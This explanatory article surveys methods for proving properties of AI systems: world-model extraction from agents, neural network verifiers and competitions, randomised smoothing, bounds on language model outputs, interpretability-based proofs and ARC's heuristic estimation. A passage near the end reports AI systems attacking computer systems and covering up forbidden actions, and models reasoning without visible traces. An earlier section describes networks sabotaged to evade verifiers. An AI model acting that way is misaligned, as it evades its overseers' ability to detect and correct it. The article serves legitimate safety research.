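However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with the estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the questioning procedure can recover an agent's existing model from its choices alone, but it does not test whether training without a model produces one.

### Rare events and other gaps

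Richens and colleagues think the theorem could help with safety. People may be unable to write accurate models of the environments in which the most capable agents operate, but the theorem implies that a model can be extracted from the agent itself, and that this model gets more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks. The researchers also argue that developers have less reason to avoid training world models on purpose if general agents have to learn them anyway.

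For a safety argument, the model would have to include the transitions that lead to accidents, and those transitions may be rare. The table below gives the theorem's error bound for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of depth 101, which correspond to 50 pushes of the door.

| True probability | Maximum error | Error relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 times |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 times |
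| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | 150 times |

So an event with a probability of one in a million could appear in the recovered model as impossible, or as about 150 times more likely than it is. If the door opens with any probability below 1.2%, a robot with δ = 0.1 answers the either-or questions by betting on "at most k" for every k, including zero. It would make the same choices if the door could never open. To make the robot distinguish a probability of one in a million from zero, the questioner would need a goal with about 750,000 pushes, or 1.5 million subgoals.

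The formula gives only an upper bound on the error, so the agent may know the probability of a rare event such as an accident precisely, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Richens and colleagues note that their method can miss knowledge that an agent has but uses badly, and that researchers might find such knowledge by examining the network's internal activity.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is also a problem for safety, because it rules out permanent damage. If a robot can fall down a shaft and never get out, the theorem doesn't apply, however capable the robot is.

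The failure rate, δ, is also hard to establish. It compares the agent with the best possible agent, and calculating that agent's performance generally requires the transition probabilities that the questioner is trying to find. A high success rate can't replace the comparison, because at k = 15 even the best robot succeeds only 57% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also show that if we know only that the agent acts consistently with its own expectations, we can recover those expectations by asking the same questions, with the same error bound. The expectations could help predict what the agent will do, but they may be wrong about the world.

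Even an accurate table of transition probabilities may not be enough to predict what happens when the environment changes. Suppose frost on a road and a low thermometer reading always appear together. The table can be the same whether the frost affects the thermometer or the thermometer affects the frost, so it doesn't show whether warming the thermometer would melt the frost. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt when the environment changes.

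Finally, the method needs separate questions for every combination of state, action and next state. The experiment's environment has 2,000 combinations, which is manageable. The small images in the discussion of Q-learning have 10³⁰ possible states, which would give about 10⁶⁰ combinations for each action. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

### Randomness, hidden states and single rewards

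The original theorem covers only agents that never randomise and always see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, δ must be below one half, since an agent with δ = 0.5 could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin.

The error bound is also looser. With 50 pushes and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.05 when the true probability is 0.01, compared with 0.015 in the original theorem. When the true probability is one in a million, the bound is about 0.03, roughly 30,000 times the true value.

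The result for hidden states applies even to an agent that can't see anything. The goals have no deadline, so after its first move a blind robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door 50 times. Only the first move requires it to know how often the door opens. The theorem applies because the questioner states the goals in terms of the true states of the environment, which the robot can't see. Cifuentes notes that if the goals were stated only in terms of what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing the environment at all. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

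Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The original questions combine very many sequences, since the door can open 15 times in 50 pushes in many different orders. Cifuentes needs only two sequences per question, such as the door opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row.

Many trained controllers take no goals as inputs and have learned to maximise only one reward. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They consider optimal policies that choose one fixed action in each state, with a reward that depends only on the state. They assume that, before seeing the policy, an observer treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely.

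With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. Each is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, because swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log₂ m bits of information.

For 20 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies about 46 bits of information about the environment, just enough to record which action the agent takes in each state. A full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about one fortieth of a bit for each. Nobody could reconstruct a useful model of the environment from the agent's choices. However, Harwood and colleagues measure only what the policy reveals, and the network that computes it may contain more.

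### One transition at a time

An agent may be very good at some things and bad at others, so a single failure rate for all goals may describe it poorly. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that has no memory and never randomises cannot keep a fixed failure rate on goals of unlimited depth.

Suppose such an agent has 99% of the best possible chance of achieving some goal. If it has to achieve the goal 11 times in a row, returning to the start each time, it has only 0.99¹¹, or about 90%, of the best possible chance. This ratio approaches zero as the number of repetitions grows. This assumes that the agent handles each repetition the same way it would handle a single attempt.

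This is consistent with the original theorem, which fixes the depth in advance, but it weakens one of the theorem's implications. Richens and colleagues point out that the recovered model becomes arbitrarily accurate if the agent keeps any failure rate below 1 on deep enough goals. If Lu and colleagues are right, an imperfect agent without memory can't keep such a rate on those goals.

Their alternative is to certify transitions one at a time. For the sticky door, they would ask the robot to choose between exactly r openings in 50 pushes and exactly r + 1, for each r from 0 to 49. If the robot's failure rate on these questions is at most δ, each answer puts an upper or lower limit on the probability that a push opens the door. The robot can then have a certificate for the door even if it does badly at everything else.

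For common transitions, the new error bound is much tighter. In tests with n = 100 attempts, it was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original bound. But the tests used only probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. For rare events the new bound is worse, because it never falls below 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)). With 50 attempts and δ = 0.1, this minimum is about 0.012, roughly 12,000 times a probability of one in a million.

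Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a 625-state maze. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent found a nearly optimal route to both. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. As in the earlier experiment, the agents planned with a model estimated from data.

The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and issues a certificate only if that probability lies within the limits implied by the agent's answers. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the probability from a simulator, from logged data or by measuring that part of the system. The method can therefore show that an agent acts in accordance with a known part of the environment, which helps in deciding where to trust it. But someone must already have an explicit model of each transition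 it certifies.

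## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

The questioning methods don't look inside an agent, but its developer can. Once training ends, the weights are fixed and the network is an exact formula, so the developer can prove input-output properties, such as the one about the braking network, without a model of the world. There are too many possible inputs to try one by one, so the verifier has to check whole ranges of them at once.

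### Bounds and branches

A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (the unit is "off"). Once a verifier has determined which units are on, the rest of the calculation is linear and easy to analyse. Verification is difficult because different inputs switch on different units.

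Suppose a tiny network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which follows ranges of values through the network. Each unit receives a value between −1 and 1, so each outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y must be between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, so it allows both to output 1 at once.

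Splitting the range of x at zero gives the exact range of y. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is off and y = x. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is off and y = −x. In both cases, y is between 0 and 1.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete. Splitting on every unit is complete, because a network has finitely many on/off combinations of units. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so verifiers are designed to compute tighter bounds before they split.

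A verifier can bound each unit's activation function above and below with straight lines, and carry those lines through the network instead of plain ranges. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. So ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and y is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting.

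Bounding each unit with lines does not always give the exact maximum. An example is w = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5), again for x between −1 and 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1.5. For a better limit, the verifier needs a line above the first unit, which is 0.75(x + 1), and a line below the second, which can be a(x − 0.5) for any slope a between 0 and 1. The best slope, 0.75, gives a limit of 1.125. To get down to 1, the verifier has to split the problem into cases, here by whether the second unit is off or on. If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and w = ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at most 1. If it is on, both units are on and w = (x + 0.5) − (x − 0.5) = 1.

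This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier first computes bounds. If they are too loose, it splits on an undecided unit or divides the input range, then repeats the process for each part until it has proved the property everywhere or found an input that violates it. The most successful verifier of recent years, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors. The α in its name refers to slopes like a, which it adjusts to tighten the bounds, and the β refers to how it uses the conditions from each split when computing bounds.

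### From aircraft to competitions

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier that extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, to networks of ReLUs. They tested it on 45 networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to steer to avoid collisions. Each network has about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants) and takes five numbers that describe the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft. One property they checked was that, at certain distances, the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The networks have since become a standard benchmark, and MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check them with commercial software.

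Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving any logic puzzle, because ReLUs can compute logical conditions. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. With enough such units, a network can test whether its inputs satisfy a long list of conditions. A fast verifier for all networks could therefore be used to determine quickly whether any such list can be satisfied.

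A polynomial-time method exists if and only if P equals NP, which is an open question. NP-completeness doesn't imply that verification time grows exponentially. It also concerns the hardest networks of each size, which may be unlike the ones people want to verify.

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool settles the problem by proving the property or finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. This figure is somewhat inflated, because 1,080 of the problems came from one set that used sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Some of α,β-CROWN's results,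 including two from a second track, were as follows.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
| Images, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
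| Images, VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which usually moves most units too little to switch them on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain several kinds of curved function as well as ReLUs, and each kind needs its own bounds. The set of transformer problems also excludes those that a simple method could prove.

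*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in a field of thirteen tools, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The problems had changed, so comparing the two percentages doesn't measure progress. Vibecheck, which two researchers made in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

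Another entry, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with line bounds, without ever splitting. This simple method found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Some of the gap in proofs may be because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Verifiers also have bugs. In 2026 the competition organisers counted one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds one.

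A better safeguard is for the verifier to output a certificate that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require this eventually. Such certificates can be very long, but *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents a way to remove unnecessary steps. This made the certificates 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, though the verification itself took 7–20% longer.

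### Certified accuracy and its cost

Much of this work concerns robustness, meaning that no small change to an input changes the network's answer. For images, researchers often let each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, change by up to a fixed number of steps. A network's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

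Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with state-of-the-art methods to make such proofs possible. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. The verifier α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
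|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Certified networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Those certified against changes of 8 steps out of 255 label 57% of CIFAR-10 correctly, compared with more than 95% for networks trained without regard to proofs. The proofs cover only about a third of the images, even though changes of this size are hard for people to see.

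The other drawback is computing time. Across the six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts timed out, so the verifier ran for about 35 days on problems it never settled. The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. With changes of 2 steps, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If every unsettled image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

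### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing requires only the ability to run the network, whatever its size or design, and does not analyse its units. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. The noise in each colour value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The guarantee applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

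Suppose the network gives a noisy copy the most likely label with probability p_A and the next most likely with probability p_B. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves the tightest possible guarantee for this kind of noise. The smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

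Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud overlaps with the old one, so the share of copies with a given label can't fall abruptly. In the worst case, the boundary between the two labels is flat and at right angles to the direction of the change. If 99% of the copies are on one side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. With a standard deviation of 0.5, moving the centre by 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16 puts it on the boundary, where the labels tie.

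The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. When these are scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 allows every value to change by about 5 steps out of 255. In an image with 150,528 values, the same radius allows every value to change by less than one step.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) sets out the standard procedure. The program first runs a small batch of noisy copies to choose the leading label. It then counts how often that label appears in a large new batch and calculates a lower bound on p_A that holds with a chosen confidence. If the bound is 0.5 or below, the program abstains. Otherwise, it sets p_B to all the remaining probability, which makes the radius σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound.

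*Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence. Each attempt then has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate, so 10,000 images could produce up to about ten false certificates on average. This guarantee is weaker than the proofs from α,β-CROWN because it holds only with a stated confidence.

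The number of copies also limits the radius. According to *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), certifying a radius of 4σ at that confidence takes about 100,000 copies. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million, even if the network gave every copy the same label. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same number of copies, but it also hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. The method works well only if developers train the original network on noisy images. The certificate also assumes that the noise is random, and an attacker who controls the random number generator could violate that assumption.

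Despite these drawbacks, smoothing was used early on to certify large networks. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) credits it with the first certificates for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that other certification methods couldn't handle.

### Short answers from language models

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt, because a program picks each token at random from the model's probabilities. Even a model that has never produced a harmful answer in tests may assign some probability to one.

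*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) presents a verifier that bounds the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a check. The check can be any program that reads the complete response and always returns the same result for the same text. The verifier builds a tree of possible responses and at each step extends the most probable unfinished one.

Suppose a response can begin with one of three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. BEAVER explores the first and finds that it leads to an acceptable response with probability 0.9 and a forbidden one with probability 0.1. This accounts for 0.54 of the total probability as acceptable and 0.06 as forbidden, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.54 and 0.94. The second token leads to acceptable and forbidden responses equally often, which narrows the range to between 0.69 and 0.79. If the engineer requires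 a 90% chance of an acceptable response, BEAVER can certify that the prompt is risky without exploring the third token.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, far larger than the networks in VNN-COMP. In three separate tasks, they checked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. For each task, they built 300 prompts to provoke bad responses. Each prompt in the code and toxicity tasks took about two minutes.

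For toxicity, BEAVER certified 279 of the 300 prompts as risky for the 70-billion-parameter model and one as safe, leaving 20 undecided. A random-sampling method with equally rigorous bounds left 266 undecided and ran the model more than four times as often. For insecure code, BEAVER left between 120 and 161 prompts undecided, depending on the model.

BEAVER can handle such large models partly because it covers only one exact prompt at a time, whereas the image verifiers' robustness proofs cover a vast set of inputs. Changing a single word of the prompt requires a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues partly make up for this by picking prompts at random from a chosen population, which let them state with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their email population were risky for every model.

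The responses were also short, with at most 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the others. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible sequences of 32 tokens. BEAVER can still work because a small number of these sequences usually have most of the probability, but this becomes less true as responses get longer. The guarantee also assumes one method of randomly picking tokens. Even a prompt classed as safe may produce a forbidden response up to 10% of the time.

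Finally, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the check. For toxicity, the check is another trained network, Detoxify, and a response fails if Detoxify scores it 0.5 or higher. BEAVER's bounds are correct for Detoxify's outputs, but Detoxify may misclassify some responses. Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same checks.

### The formula and the chip

Most proofs about ReLU networks treat the network as a function of real numbers. But computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can matter. In the common 64-bit format, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ gives 0, while subtracting before adding gives 1.

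Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to sabotage a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added units that detect the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order of its operations, and make the network give wrong answers under certain conditions. In one test, on the same graphics processor with the same software, a network labelled 98.11% of the digits correctly when it processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

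Szász and colleagues then ran eight well-known verifiers on the sabotaged networks. All eight missed the sabotage that depended on precision and the hardest version of the sabotage that depended on order. The hardest version never caused wrong answers in the settings they tried, but it could in others. The verifiers caught the easiest version. Their proofs for the others may be correct for the real-number function, but the computer evaluates a different function.

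Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can matter even when nobody has sabotaged the network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs to an existing network that violated properties a verifier had reported as proved. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. When the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, the number of incorrect results from one tool, CORA, rose from 2 to 20.

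For 2026, the organisers chose one fixed version of the software for running every counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software. Szász and colleagues think a verifier can be sound for a deployed network if the computer always performs the operations in the same order and the verifier exactly matches that order and the computer's precision and rounding. Otherwise, they expect verifying the deployed network to be much harder than verifying the real-number function.

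So a proof about a network does rely on an explicit model, but of the computer rather than the world. As with Lee's chips, the developer can make the computer fit the model, here by choosing its hardware and software.

### Right answers and good outcomes

A proof of robustness shows that a network's answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit, a verifier can prove that the mistake is robust. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but it can be measured only on images that people have already labelled, which excludes the new images a car's camera will record.

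The permitted changes also tend to be easy to write down, and may have little to do with what happens on a road. Rain or a new viewing angle can change many pixels by far more than 8 steps. One set of problems in VNN-COMP concerns camera movements, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems in 2025. But these movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and working out which pixel values each one could produce also required a detailed three-dimensional map of the room.

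To prove an outcome property, such as that two aircraft never collide, a verifier also needs a description of how the aircraft fly. Some of the competition's other problems build such a description into the network. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, the description is a second trained network, which generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading. The proof therefore covers only views that this network can generate. For a small four-rotor drone, a trained network approximates the equations of flight, and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems about whether the controller is stable. Those results apply to a real drone only if it flies as the network predicts.

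## Can such proofs reach large, general networks?

Branch-and-bound verifiers treat a network as an arbitrary formula, and the number of cases they may have to check grows very quickly with the network's size. But if a trained network does well at a task, its weights probably contain some regular procedure for doing it, and a verifier that used this procedure might be able to skip most of the cases. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such procedures.

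### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 very small transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

The networks do this with attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each input contributes to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller would, and the network copies the inputs to its output in proportion to their weights. For the sequence 50, 40, 12, 7, almost all the weight goes to 50. For 50, 49, 49, 49, only about 53% of the weight goes to 50, which leaves less room for error.

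Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this mechanism to different degrees. Three of them show the range.

| What the proof goes through | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. It requires no understanding of the network, but adding a fifth number to each sequence would make the proof at least 64 times longer.

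The middle proof relies on the network only mixing its inputs. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right whenever a sequence contains just the largest number, the last number and one of the others, it is also right when the others appear together. The verifier only has to check the simpler sequences, but when the network gets one of those wrong, the verifier has to count every sequence that depends on it as wrong, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

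The shortest proof avoids going through triples of numbers. It finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds them up, even if those worst cases could never occur together. Without a trick that uses the fact that some parts hardly vary, the guarantee drops to 34.9%. Avoiding triples would matter more in a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁵ triples but only 10¹⁰ pairs.

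The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Suppose the explanation leaves out 10,000 small terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1. But a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign must allow for a total of 100. In Gross and colleagues' networks, simplifying each of the matrices behind attention separately led to an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Their networks had only one layer, and if they are right, the problem should get worse in networks with many.

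In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross applied the method to networks that had learned another small task, combining the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The proofs ran about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a shorter proof. That would be useful even if the method didn't work on large networks.

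### Turning networks into programs

If researchers understood a network completely, they could write it out as an ordinary program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running state. Their method tries to translate the state into whole numbers or bits, records how these change with each input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the changes. The result is a Python program. For example, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a 1, so its program can be the addition rule taught at school.

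The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 did not solve. GPT-4 solved 30 tasks in total. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the same idea to attention in transformers.

Engineers can verify an extracted program with standard tools, but the proof applies to the network only if the two agree on every input. They could avoid this problem by using the program instead of the network. That makes sense for binary addition but probably won't work for tasks like recognising pedestrians, which people train networks to do because nobody knows a short program that does them.

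### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, no longer requires proof. Its researchers study heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. In the example of the 10,000 small terms, a heuristic argument would give an estimate of about 1 for the total, although nobody has proved that the signs are unrelated.

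The aim is to estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in tests. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ tests, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

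The estimate depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The center answers that such a connection must have a structural reason, which someone could find and use to correct the estimate. This is a conjecture about computation in general, and an estimate based on it isn't a guarantee in the way that α,β-CROWN's bounds are.

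ARC is now working towards what it calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is roughly that, for any computation on random inputs, some "mechanistic" method given suitable advice about the computation's structure can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. Mechanistic methods never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour, though ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

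The best results so far are for untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes a method for layered ReLU networks with random weights. It starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the mean, spread and finer statistics of each layer's values from those of the layer before, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling, which runs the network on random inputs, while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With the same amount of computation as N random tests, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, where sampling is almost useless. The method does less well as networks get deeper. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with networks of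 eight hidden layers (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

Trained networks are much harder. Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They failed to understand another with 432 parameters despite substantial effort. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on that network.

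In December 2026, the center also had to give up a conjecture that it had hoped to use as a shortcut. When a program estimates an average from n random samples, its expected squared error is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the total error over all sample sizes is infinite. The center's researchers had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always make this total finite, and so do slightly better than sampling. They could then have asked AI systems to search for methods with a finite total error, which is easy to state formally, instead of trying to define "mechanistic".

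Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that counts queries instead of computing time. They checked the counterexample with the proof assistant Lean, and they think the main version is very likely false too. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle. Hilton and colleagues say they had spent about a person-year on the conjecture, and that this was a mistake because AI systems were predictably going to be good at such problems.

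In *returning to arc*, the center's executive director estimates about a 10% chance that it will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. To show how much work remains, the essay gives the example of GPT-5.6's success rate on a certain kind of randomly generated maths problem, which is easy to measure but which nobody can predict by analysing how the model works.

### Less ambitious interpretability

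Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making full explanation their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had mainly tried to break networks into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months.

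One reason is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Lindsey also points to more urgent work, such as finding out why Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic now uses some of the team's tools to monitor its models, though the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

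Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual units in models with up to trillions of parameters. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that the units are predictable and that short descriptions capture what they do.

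Even if this is right, it may not help much with proofs. A description of what a unit usually responds to gives no limit on what it does the rest of the time. A proof about the whole network would need such limits for all the units, and the errors would then compound, as they did for Gross and colleagues with one layer.

### Rice's theorem

The difficulties described so far are practical, but people sometimes cite Rice's theorem as evidence that verifying general AI is impossible in principle. The theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It states that no single method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

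To see why, suppose a method could always decide whether a program ever prints the word "fire". Take any program that prints nothing, and add a final instruction to print "fire". The new program prints the word if and only if the original finishes. So the method could decide whether any such program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant when a network runs in a loop with unlimited memory, because such a system can carry out any program. It doesn't apply to a single run of a fixed network on a computer. That network has finitely many possible inputs and always finishes, so checking every input would settle any question about its outputs. The obstacle is computing time, as the NP-completeness result suggests.

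But the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Many individual programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. A verifier can return "proved", "refuted" or "unknown", and a developer can refuse to use anything that it hasn't proved. No unsafe system then gets through, though the developer also has to give up some safe ones.

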